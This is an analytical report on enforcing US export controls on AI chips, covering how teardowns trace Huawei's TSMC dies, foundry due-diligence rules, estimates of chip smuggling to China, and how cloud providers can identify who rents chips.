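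CSIS, a Washington research institute, put the number of dies at more than two million, citing government sources. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million that matched Sophgo's design and probably went to Huawei. PhoneArena's *Huawei’s chip workaround could cost Apple’s chipmaker over $1 billion* gives both figures but calls the dies "chips", which can mislead because Huawei's later processor, the Ascend 910C, contains two of them. Three million dies would therefore make at most 1.5 million processors.

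The often-repeated figure of $1 billion or more for TSMC's possible fine comes from two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters in April 2025 (The Japan Times, 2025), and it has no official source. Cao (2025), in *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*, added that it was unclear how or when the case might end. No published charge or settlement is known to have confirmed the figure since.

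A $1 billion fine is at least possible. Fines can reach twice the value of the transactions, so a fine that size would require at least $500 million of sales. If the die measures 650 square millimetres, about 82 fit on a wafer. If 70% of them work and a wafer costs $10,000, 2.9 million good dies would take about 50,000 wafers and cost about $500 million. Two million good dies would cost only about $350 million, which would cap the fine at about $700 million.

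Earlier settlements over sales to Huawei were far milder than a fine of twice the goods' value would be. Seagate paid $300 million over $1.1 billion of hard drives, or about 27% of their value. Bosch paid half the value of shipments worth about $72 million, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Robert Bosch GmbH (Bosch) To Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026).

### How a teardown identifies the maker

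A laboratory first records where and when it bought the processor and copies the markings on the package. X-rays then show how many dies the package holds and where the memory is. Technicians remove the metal lid, dissolve or grind away the packaging material, and photograph the exposed dies. They measure each die and polish it down layer by layer, looking for part numbers, logos or copyright dates that designers and foundries often leave in the metal.

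Markings are easy to leave out or fake, so the laboratory also looks for evidence of the manufacturing process. It cuts a thin slice through the die with an ion beam and measures the transistors and wiring with an electron microscope. Suppose one foundry spaces its transistor gates 57 nanometres apart and another uses 63. Fifty gaps span 2.85 micrometres in one chip and 3.15 in the other, a difference that an electron microscope resolves easily. The laboratory compares several such measurements, and the chip's materials, with those of chips of known origin.

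This teardown procedure identifies the foundry but not its customer. To find the customer, somebody has to compare the die's layout with the foundry's design files and orders, which an outside laboratory cannot see. A teardown is therefore most useful when a regulator or the foundry follows it up.

Photographs alone can mislead investigators about which foundry made a chip. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* compared the 910B with the older Ascend 910, which TSMC had made, and presented their different layouts as differences between an SMIC chip and a TSMC chip. A new layout shows that Huawei changed the design, but the same foundry could still have made the chip. In *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*, Tom's Hardware had also thought it impossible for Huawei to get such a complex design past TSMC through an intermediary. The same article reports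 that Huawei told Bloomberg the 910B did not exist.

Both foundries may have supplied dies for processors with the same name, and one teardown cannot rule this out. If a share *p* of all 910Bs contains TSMC dies, the chance that *n* randomly chosen processors all do is *p*ⁿ. Finding TSMC dies in one processor is compatible with almost any share. Finding them in ten out of ten would make a share below 74% unlikely, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 5%. But the processors would have to come from different batches, and investigators usually have to use whichever ones they can obtain.

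TechInsights (2025) confirms it analysed the 910B's dies and packaging in 2024 and completed initial analyses of the 910C's components by August 2025. Only its subscribers can read the measurements. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* reports that the 910C also contained memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, so one teardown can give investigators leads on several inputs.

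Dating a die is harder than identifying its maker. TSMC could lawfully make chips for Huawei until September 2020, so a TSMC die in a processor sold in 2024 might have come from old stock. A date code on the package may show only the packaging date, which could be years after fabrication. A copyright date in the metal gives the age of the design. The foundry's production records are the best evidence, because they show when each batch of wafers left the factory.

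A match also cannot show what anyone knew. TSMC may have believed Sophgo, and another company could in principle have bought Sophgo's chips and resold them. Resale is a weak explanation if the design was Huawei's own, because someone must then have arranged the order before fabrication began. Proving who arranged it would require emails, payment records or witnesses.

### The due-diligence rule for foundries

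BIS responded in January 2025 by reversing the burden of proof. The rule covers logic chips that a foundry makes on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a finer one, and chips with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon's surface. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that such a chip is a controlled data-centre chip. The original rule gave them three ways to overcome the presumption:

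- the chip's designer has "approved" or "authorised" status
- the foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors
- a packaging company on a BIS list gives the same attestation

If the package contains no HBM, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion for shipments completed in 2027 and 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later. BIS chose these measures because a foundry can verify its own process and confirm the transistor count with the packager. The count covers the whole package, so splitting a processor into smaller dies doesn't get it under the limit. A single 300-square-millimetre die at the density used earlier has 27 billion transistors and is under the limit, but a package with two of them has 54 billion and exceeds it.

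The US government has vetted the approved designers. The first list had 33, including Nvidia, Apple and Boeing. An authorised designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or one of certain other countries, mostly US allies, and must not have an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The foundry completes a vetting form for each authorised designer and reports the products and quantities to BIS every quarter. Warning signs on the form include a freight company named as the final destination and a party that seems to be paying too much.

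Authorised status was due to become temporary in April 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed the change to 31 December 2026. From then on, a designer has to apply for approval and counts as authorised for only 180 days after applying.

The Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the rule on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which narrows the routes for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips. According to National Law Review, a transistor count no longer overcomes the presumption for a designer that is located in China or has an ultimate parent there. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that controlled chips now need a licence for any destination if their designer is neither approved nor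 authorised. This also affects Israeli designers, because they cannot qualify as authorised.

TSMC has told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets a US licence, according to two people cited in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*. Chinese designers can generally still order 28- and 40-nanometre chips without HBM or advanced packaging. Another source said some Chinese AI companies used TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the day the rule took effect. TSMC said it would comply with the rule and did not comment on market rumours.

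The rule catches many harmless chips, since chips for phones and televisions are also made with 16-nanometre processes. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), which relays a Nikkei Asia report, mentions delays for designers outside China as well.

Under the current rule, Sophgo could not get its order through without a licence, but a better-hidden front might. A company headquartered in Taiwan with nominee shareholders could claim authorised status as long as nobody discovered its Chinese parent. TSMC addresses this risk in its new guidance by asking about parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, even for orders from Taiwan, Europe or the United States. It now relies more on tracing who owns its customer and less on guessing what a chip can do.

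### Linking factories in Shenzhen to Huawei

Huawei may also be getting chips from factories that other companies own on paper. In October 2022, Bloomberg reported that a former Huawei executive ran Pengxinwei (PXW), which was building a chip factory near Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen, and that Huawei would probably buy most of its output. The United States put PXW on the Entity List that December. In August 2023, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, warned that Huawei had acquired at least two existing plants and was building three more. It suspected Huawei of using other companies' names to get around US restrictions on buying equipment.

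The Financial Times published satellite images in May 2025 of three sites in Shenzhen's Guanlan district, where construction had advanced rapidly since 2022. It reported that Huawei ran one of them, a production line for advanced chips, and linked the other two to SwaySure, a memory maker, and SiCarrier, which makes chipmaking tools. Industry sources told the newspaper that Huawei had helped the two companies raise money and shared staff and technology with them. Huawei denied any connection with them.

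Analysts can date a chip factory's construction by comparing satellite images from different months and looking for the large windowless halls, gas tanks, exhaust equipment and electrical substations it needs. The three sites were similar in architectural style, but this is weak evidence of a common owner, because the same city government or contractor could explain it. Company records list investment funds of Shenzhen's government, not Huawei, as the backers of several firms in the suspected network, so an ownership calculation would point to the city.

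Equipment purchases are another kind of evidence. The US House select committee on China obtained sales data from five large toolmakers and reported in October 2025 that Chinese customers had spent about $38 billion with them in 2024. It named SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn as buyers of particular concern because of their suspected role in Huawei's network. A purchase shows what a factory could make, but not who controls it. A large order from a young company with few known customers also raises the question of who will use the output.

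The combined evidence makes it likely that Huawei helped build this network and expected to use it. The evidence that Huawei controls SwaySure or SiCarrier is weaker, because it comes mainly from unnamed sources and Huawei denies having control. A supply contract that reserved most of a factory's output for Huawei, or proof that Huawei chose the factory's managers, would be much more convincing.

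US regulators do not need that level of proof to act. In December 2024 they added 140 parties to the Entity List, including SwaySure and SiCarrier, and applied special controls on chipmaking tools to 16 listed companies, according to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*. The following month BIS extended those controls to any facility that makes advanced logic or memory chips, if the supplier knows the equipment is going there. The supplier therefore has to know what the facility makes, and renaming the company that runs it does not avoid the controls.

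### Following the machines

Chipmaking tools are easier to track than chips because there are fewer of them and they need regular maintenance. A lithography machine arrives in many crates, and the manufacturer's engineers usually install it, then return to maintain it and replace parts. An auditor can compare the serial numbers and delivery addresses in the toolmaker's sales records with its records of service visits and spare-part orders. If a machine's owner suddenly stops ordering parts, the machine may be idle, or somebody may have moved it.

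The number of machines also limits how much a factory can produce. Suppose a lithography machine exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time. It makes about 115,000 exposures in a 30-day month. If each wafer needs 40 exposures on that type of machine, one machine can process about 2,900 wafers a month and ten can process 29,000. If a factory owns ten but declares only 10,000 wafers a month, its owner should explain the difference. The owner may be preparing for growth, but an inspector should check whether all ten machines are still at the factory.

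Toolmakers' records are less reliable for used machines, because the manufacturer may lose track of one that passes through several dealers. Foreign toolmakers' records will also cover less of each new factory in China as chipmakers there install more Chinese-made tools. China reportedly requires chipmakers that build or expand factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers (The Tech Portal, *TSMC secures annual US licence to import chipmaking equipment for China operations*, 2026).

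Licences create another record. TSMC's factory in Nanjing, which makes 16-nanometre and older chips, used to receive American equipment under a broad authorisation. Since the start of 2026 it has needed an annual licence, and Samsung and SK Hynix have similar licences for their Chinese plants. US officials can now review these factories' imports each year.

Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the December 2024 US rules also cover foreign-made tools that contain any American chip, and that exporters should presume every tool does. Controls on shipments to China as a whole apply to a narrow set of tools, while the 16 specially listed companies face restrictions on nearly all types.

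The MATCH Act, which was part of the annual US defence bill but not yet law in early December 2026, would go further. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* describes the act, which is meant to make US allies restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. American officials would first negotiate with the allies' governments. The administration would then have to impose its own controls on foreign companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. An earlier version would have banned these companies from servicing restricted machines already in China, but Eastland reports that the current text allows servicing with US permission.

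That change also matters for detection. US officials could learn from a service request where a machine is and who operates it. Under a ban, Chinese factories would have to rely on their own engineers and whatever parts they could find. The machines might wear out sooner, but the manufacturer's staff would no longer visit, so they could not notice that one had moved.

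## Counting chips from factory to owner

Chips leave the factory by the million and, unlike lithography machines, need no visits from the manufacturer's engineers. An auditor can still estimate how many exist and subtract the ones with known owners. What remains is the *unexplained balance*:

unexplained balance = chips produced − chips traced to owners − chips retired

Suppose factories have made an estimated 1,000,000 chips of one model, auditors have traced 850,000 to their current owners, and former owners have scrapped 30,000. That leaves 120,000 unaccounted for. Smugglers may have taken them, but some could be in a warehouse or belong to small companies that the auditors didn't ask. If the production estimate was too high, some of the 120,000 were never made.

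### Estimating production

An auditor can estimate production from a chip designer's revenue, from packaging capacity or from memory supply. In an invented example, a designer earns $24 billion from AI chips in a quarter at an average price of $30,000, which implies 800,000 chips. Its packaging supplier completes 55,000 wafers, each with room for 15 chips, and 95% of the chips work, which gives about 784,000. Memory makers deliver 6.8 million stacks, enough for 850,000 chips at eight stacks each.

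These figures are compatible. An average price of $30,600 would lower the revenue estimate to 784,000 chips, and the designer may have put the spare memory in stock. If the packaging supplier had completed enough wafers for a million chips, the auditor would need to ask where the other 200,000 went. The auditor could not find that gap from revenue alone, because revenue covers only the sales a company reports.

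Production and sales figures have to cover matching periods. Chips ship eight weeks after packaging, so January's packaging output corresponds to March's sales. Production also includes stock that has no buyer yet. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, equal to about 30% of its recent quarterly sales.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates chip sales mainly from revenue, prices and company disclosures. Its Nvidia estimates are the most reliable, because Nvidia has disclosed the number of chips it shipped from its two main recent generations, Hopper and Blackwell. Its estimates for Amazon's Trainium chips are the least reliable. For most estimates, the top of the 90% interval is about twice the bottom, so a central estimate of 1 million chips might have a range of roughly 700,000 to 1.4 million.

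### Epoch AI's ownership figures

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten cited Epoch AI data that put the world's AI chips at 20.2 million and traced 15.7 million of them to identified companies. Both figures are in H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Of the remaining 4.5 million or so, Chinese customers own 1.12 million and other owners 3.36 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) supports this reading of the unit. It attributes about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world total, to Google and just over 5% to Chinese companies, and both percentages fit a total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. The 15.7 million also matches the sum of Epoch AI's separate estimates for the companies it tracks.

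| Owner, end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Five US hyperscalers (71% of the total) | 14.3 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 |
| xAI | 0.55 |
| Chinese customers, official purchases | 1.12 |
| Other owners | 3.36 |
| Total | 20.2 |

The number of physical chips in a total given in H100-equivalents depends on the chip model. Epoch AI counts about 100,000 Blackwell chips at a Texas data centre as 250,000 H100-equivalents, so a million missing H100-equivalents could be just 400,000 Blackwells. They could also be more than three million of Nvidia's older A100s, since Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts 400 A100s as 126 H100-equivalents.

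Most of the 15.7 million "traced" chips were assigned to owners by estimate, without anyone following them to a building. For the hyperscalers, Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's statements that its largest cloud customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that half between companies using analysts' estimates, then adjusts the result to fit each company's capital spending. For example, it raised Meta's share for 2025 from about 11% to 13% because Meta's spending had grown so quickly. It also allows for discounts. If hyperscalers buy half of all chips and pay 10% less than everyone else, they get 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, times as many chips per dollar as the average price implies.

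The CoreWeave estimate is closer to a real count. During 2024 the company added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts of capacity, or 1,472 watts per GPU. For 2025 it reported only the added capacity, 490 megawatts. Epoch AI divided that by the power needs of the chips then on sale and estimated that CoreWeave had added about 247,000 more GPUs. At typical rental prices, the estimated fleet would have earned $4.93 billion that year, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. Including stock awaiting installation, Epoch AI estimated the total at 852,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 811,000 to 866,000. The method works well because CoreWeave publishes its power capacity, which a company hiding chips would not do.

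The ranges elsewhere are wider. Google's TPUs, for example, come to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Bookkeeping errors can matter as much as bad data. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records an error, found in April 2026, in subtracting Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. It had inflated both that category and the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as all of China's official purchases.

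"Other" also includes many legitimate owners. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects outside the United States, businesses that run their own models, and research laboratories. Tesla alone reported 120,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025. Counting all 3.36 million as missing would therefore be a serious mistake.

The ownership data stop at the end of 2025, and the total has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI puts cumulative sales at about 16 million H100-equivalents by September 2025, so the last quarter of that year added about 4 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the total would have reached roughly 40 million by the end of September 2026. This is only an extrapolation, but Google's design partner Broadcom did ship 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third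 quarter of 2026.

### A test from nuclear accounting

The International Atomic Energy Agency audits civilian nuclear plants with a similar balance. Its inspectors take a plant's opening stock of nuclear material, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they measure in the plant. They call the difference *material unaccounted for*. Because every measurement has some error, the difference is rarely zero even when no material has been diverted, so inspectors need a rule for when to investigate.

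The rule depends on the balance's standard error, σ, which describes the typical size of the combined measurement errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution and inspectors accept a false alarm 5% of the time, they investigate whenever the unexplained balance exceeds 1.645σ. When an amount M is really missing, the chance of an alarm is

Φ(M/σ − 1.645),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. The table applies this formula to a missing 1 million H100-equivalents, after the auditor has subtracted an estimate for legitimate small owners.

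| Standard error (million) | Balance that triggers an alarm (million) | Chance of detecting a missing 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3.29 | 13% |
| 1.0 | 1.64 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 64% |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | over 99.9% |

The standard error of 2 million is an assumption, equal to about 10% of the world total at the end of 2025. With that error, an auditor would have an 87% chance of missing the theft of a million units. To detect the loss 95% of the time, the auditor would need a standard error of about 0.3 million. Better market research is unlikely to achieve that, because the range for Google's TPUs alone implies a standard error of about 0.4 million. The stock is also growing. If it has reached 40 million and the error is still 10%, the chance of detecting a missing million falls to about 8%, only slightly above the false-alarm rate.

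Installation delays can create a large gap between chips sold and chips running, even without theft. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if new chips take one quarter to install, and about 12 million if they take two. An inspector who counted every working chip that day would have found 4 million to 8 million fewer than the sales figures suggested. Retired chips add to the uncertainty. Epoch AI doesn't subtract them, reasonably, because most chips are new, but scrapping 2% of the stock would remove 400,000 H100-equivalents. A company could also claim to have scrapped chips that it had sold.

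A deeper problem is that the nuclear test compares two independent measurements, and Epoch AI's data mostly do not. The researchers estimate Nvidia's sales, assign a percentage of them to the hyperscalers, and label the rest "Other". If a smuggler buys 50,000 chips through a small server company, those chips are already counted in "Other", and the balance doesn't change. If Nvidia mistakenly attributes them to Microsoft, they disappear from the balance. A real test would require counting chips at their destination without using the sales figures, as Epoch AI partly did for CoreWeave and xAI.

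### Why serial numbers matter more than better totals

Nuclear inspectors find large totals hard to verify. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the balance has a standard error of 1%, the error is 80 kilograms. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb. Inspectors have a much easier job at a power station that holds sealed fuel assemblies, because each assembly has its own number and they can find a missing one by checking the numbers against a list.

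AI chips can be audited in the same way if the auditor has the seller's list of serial numbers. Suppose a cloud company bought 10,000 chips and 500 have gone. An estimate based on the building's power use, with a standard error of 3%, would flag the gap only about half the time. If the auditor instead picks 60 serial numbers at random from the seller's list and asks the company to produce those chips, the chance of picking at least one missing chip is

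1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 95%.

The check also identifies a particular chip, with an invoice, a delivery date and a buyer who can answer questions. Comparing lists from several companies can also reveal one serial number in two places or a chip that no seller recorded. A more precise world total would not provide these leads.

However, serial number labels can be faked. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US House committee cites a December 2024 investigation by The Information, which found that smugglers expecting an inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines. An inspector should therefore read the number from the hardware electronically and look for duplicates elsewhere. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, one broker's $120 million order was large enough that Nvidia required its staff to visit and check the installation. Such a visit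 can confirm where the chips are that day, but the owner can move them afterwards.

### Comparing two records of the same sale

Without serial numbers, an auditor can compare different records of the same goods. Nvidia, for example, switched from reporting sales by billing location to reporting them by customer headquarters, which moved $7.9 billion of its 2024 billings to Chinese firms. CBS News reports that the old method attributed nearly half of that year's sales to the United States, 18% to Singapore and 13% to China. A Chinese company that paid through a Singapore office counted as Singaporean, so an auditor who used billing addresses to estimate Chinese ownership would have underestimated it.

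The $7.9 billion covers sales that may have been legal, including products designed for the Chinese market, so it is not an estimate of smuggling. The new method also misses some Chinese ownership, since it still counts sales to Chinese-owned RiCloud AI as American, according to CBS News. Server makers are even harder to classify. In Nvidia's latest full year, about 20% of its revenue came from customers headquartered in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia estimates that 76% of the data-centre part of those sales was for end customers in the United States and Europe, which leaves almost a quarter for everywhere else. It bases this estimate on purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data.

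Customs records offer an independent check, because the exporting and importing countries both record a shipment. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling could explain why China's figure is $3.2 billion higher. Trading in these chips is legal inside China, so an importer there has little reason to lie to customs, but the exporter in Malaysia has a strong reason to describe the goods as something else or name a different destination.

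The sixfold difference could also have innocent explanations. Servers may be shipped through a third place, so that Malaysia records a server as an export to Hong Kong, while China records the same server as an import from Malaysia because it was made there. An auditor can test this by checking whether Malaysia's recorded exports to Hong Kong and Singapore are unusually high. Import values usually include freight and insurance while export values don't, but that would account for a difference of only a few per cent. The customs category includes servers without any restricted chips.

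A surge in trade is weaker evidence than a mismatch. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier. Smuggling could explain some of the increase, but Malaysia was also building data centres, and "computer systems" can include ordinary machines. At the prices in the Super Micro case discussed below, the full $3.2 billion gap would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

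### Estimating how many chips smugglers diverted

The best-known early estimate is that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made it in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. They multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese black market by the number of chips each seller might handle. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter, used their figure as a starting point for an estimate that also covered 2025.

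Epoch AI combined two estimates of its own. For the *diversion* estimate, it listed the alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The result depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. In a simplified calculation where 140,000 H100-equivalents from the alleged cases reached China, the total would be 560,000 if investigators had found 25% of all smuggling, 1.4 million if they had found 10%, and 175,000 if they had found 80%. Epoch AI's central detection rate is about 25%, which it chose partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud because it lacked direct evidence.

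The *resale* estimate starts at the buyers' end of the supply chain, with the number of sellers. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in China and spoke to 25 of them, while The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. If 75 sellers each handle 2,000 chips a year, that makes 150,000 chips. Epoch AI's central assumption is that 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, so the total would be about 183,000. The estimate's weak point is the average number of chips per seller, for which Epoch AI's range is about 200 to 12,000.

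The diversion method gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the resale method gave 700,000. Epoch AI averaged them, with more weight on diversion, and got 660,000.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 (20,000–800,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Zakaria | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

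These are 90% ranges, and Epoch AI converted CNAS's figure to H100-equivalents. The estimates differ more in computing capacity than in the number of chips, because Epoch AI assumes that more of the smuggled chips were powerful Blackwells.

The three estimates are not independent, so their agreement is less reassuring. Zakaria built on CNAS's figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale method from CNAS, so an error in CNAS's original assumptions could affect all three. Epoch AI's combined range is also probably too narrow. It is narrower than either of the two ranges it averages, which is justified only if their errors are independent, and both methods rely on much of the same press reporting.

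Customs data give some independent support. Epoch AI's import records suggest that about 10% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. This is close to the estimate from adding 660,000 smuggled units to China's official 1.12 million, which gives about 9% of the world total at the end of 2025. However, the periods don't match exactly, and a chip's location doesn't show who owns it.

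The global balance would probably not have revealed smuggling on this scale. With a standard error of 2 million, the nuclear test would flag a missing 660,000 only about 9% of the time. The smuggled chips would make up roughly a fifth of the "Other" category, and the totals would not distinguish them from a Canadian cloud company's purchases.

### Court cases and Nvidia's denial

Court cases can provide a minimum if the auditor separates what defendants admitted from what prosecutors allege. Operation Gatekeeper, a US investigation that became public in December 2025, led to guilty pleas by the Texas company Hao Global and its owner. Prosecutors said the network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. According to Epoch AI, the plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. That number is firm but less than 0.3% of Epoch AI's central estimate.

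In the largest case, the Justice Department in March 2026 accused Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, of a scheme to smuggle $2.5 billion of servers to Chinese customers through a company in South-East Asia. Liaw denies the charges. CBS News reports that his alleged "fixer" pleaded guilty in October. Super Micro says that the people involved no longer have ties to the company and that its current executives knew nothing of the alleged smuggling.

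Even the indictment supports several totals. It states that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, which at the same average price would be about 29,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reads other passages as suggesting that at least half of the $2.5 billion in servers got there. The full $2.5 billion would be about 141,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's full list of alleged cases totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents, but Super Micro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of it. Without those two, roughly 30,000 remain. The 282,000 is therefore not a minimum, and Epoch AI does not present it as one. The list also goes out of date quickly. CBS News describes a separate $300 million case against Greg Lui, a Californian businessman whom prosecutors accuse of sending chips to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Lui, who has pleaded not guilty, is not on Epoch AI's April list.

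Counts based only on documents are even smaller. C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese procurement records and Asian trade data for restricted Nvidia chips. It found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 chips between July 2025 and January 2026. These totals are almost certainly far too low because C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents. However, the documents show that restricted chips reached identifiable buyers, which statistical estimates cannot show.

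After the Hao Global pleas, Nvidia can no longer defend its 2025 claim, reported by Tom's Hardware, that "there is no evidence of chip diversion". It could more easily defend the weaker claim that diversion is small compared with its sales, since Epoch AI's central estimate is that diverted chips make up only about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI also thinks smuggling is unlikely to close much of the gap between Chinese companies and the American hyperscalers.

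But 3% of the world's capacity would be about a third of China's, and more than the 400,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips that Epoch AI estimates Chinese customers have bought officially since 2022. Diversion that is insignificant to Nvidia's business could therefore still matter to the effect of export controls on China. Nvidia could strengthen its case by publishing how many serial numbers its staff looked for at customers' sites and how many they found.

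## Establishing who uses chips through the cloud

An auditor can check every serial number in a data centre without learning who uses the chips. A company can rent the chips over the internet from another continent, and the chips' owner may never learn the company's name. To find the user, the auditor has to follow a chain of rental contracts, usually starting with the cloud provider's records.

### From chip owner to end user

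Suppose a leasing company in Tokyo owns 2,000 AI chips in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, and a laboratory in Shenzhen runs its work on them through several other companies.

| Party | Role | Customer it knows |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo leasing company | Owns the chips | The cloud company |
| Johor site operator | Supplies the building, power and guards | The cloud company |
| Singapore cloud company | Runs the machines and rents them out | The reseller |
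| Dubai reseller | Buys computing in bulk and sells it on | The software company |
| London software company | Rents the cluster as tenant | The laboratory |
| Shenzhen laboratory | End user | None |

Only the London company knows about the laboratory. US regulators recognised this division of roles in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that they never enforced. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the rule took into account that different parties might own the site, guard it, own the chips, run the chips' digital security and use the computing.

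The laboratory could rent the chips lawfully because export controls traditionally apply to goods, software and technology sent abroad, whereas a cloud customer receives only the results of its calculations. BIS concluded in 2009 that supplying computing capacity was outside its regulations and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

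Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company with Chinese headquarters, wherever the company receives them. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS guidance of May 2026 confirmed that this requirement covers overseas subsidiaries. The laboratory's subsidiary in Johor could therefore rent all 2,000 chips, but a supplier would have needed a licence to send it even one.

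The Institute for Progress, a Washington research institute, forecasts that remote access to rented chips could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* relays this forecast from a Nikkei Asia report. Counts of chips inside China don't include those rented abroad.

### What a provider can observe

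A cloud provider can learn about a tenant without reading its data. Payment records show who pays, from which bank and in which country. At $2 per chip-hour, 2,000 chips cost about $2.9 million a month, so a tenant with ten employees and no obvious income must have another source of money. If another company pays the bill, the provider can ask why. Payment in cryptocurrency, or through a reseller, hides the source of the money.

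Account records can connect tenants that claim to be unrelated. Two accounts may share a telephone number, a security key or an administrator who logs in to both from the same internet address. A shared internet address alone is weak evidence, because thousands of people can use the same VPN. A shared security key is much stronger evidence, because whoever holds it can operate both accounts.

The provider also knows how many chips each tenant has and for how long, because it bills for them. It can estimate the amount of computing from

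operations = chips × peak rate × utilisation × seconds.

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak rate that the work achieves. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. For 10,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, the total is

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) = 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

The provider may have to guess the utilisation, but a range of 30% to 50% still gives 2.3 to 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations. Even the low estimate is more than twice the 10²⁵ operations of training compute at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The provider can't conclude from the total that the tenant trained a model, because answering users' questions also takes compute.

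Network traffic helps distinguish chips training a single model from chips running a chatbot. Training chips constantly exchange updates with each other and may send little to the outside world, while chips running a chatbot exchange messages with its users all day, and the busiest hours can hint at the users' time zone. These patterns are only indications, and confirming what a workload does requires further checks on the hardware.

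Traffic between accounts can be more revealing. Suppose two tenants are secretly training one model with 100 billion parameters, and each update uses two bytes per parameter. If their clusters exchange complete updates every 20 seconds, each cluster sends 200 gigabytes per update, or 80 gigabits a second. Unrelated companies would have little reason to sustain that rate for weeks. But if the clusters exchange updates 500 times less often, the average falls to 0.16 gigabits a second, which could pass for routine backups.

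How much a provider can see depends on the service it sells. A provider that manages the tenant's software sees more than one that rents out whole machines, and a site operator may see only power and network use. A provider that sells to a reseller may have one account for dozens of tenants, and can measure their combined computing accurately without knowing who they are.

### One customer with several accounts

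Many proposals require checks only on customers who use more than a certain amount of computing. Such a threshold fails if the provider cannot tell that several accounts serve one party.

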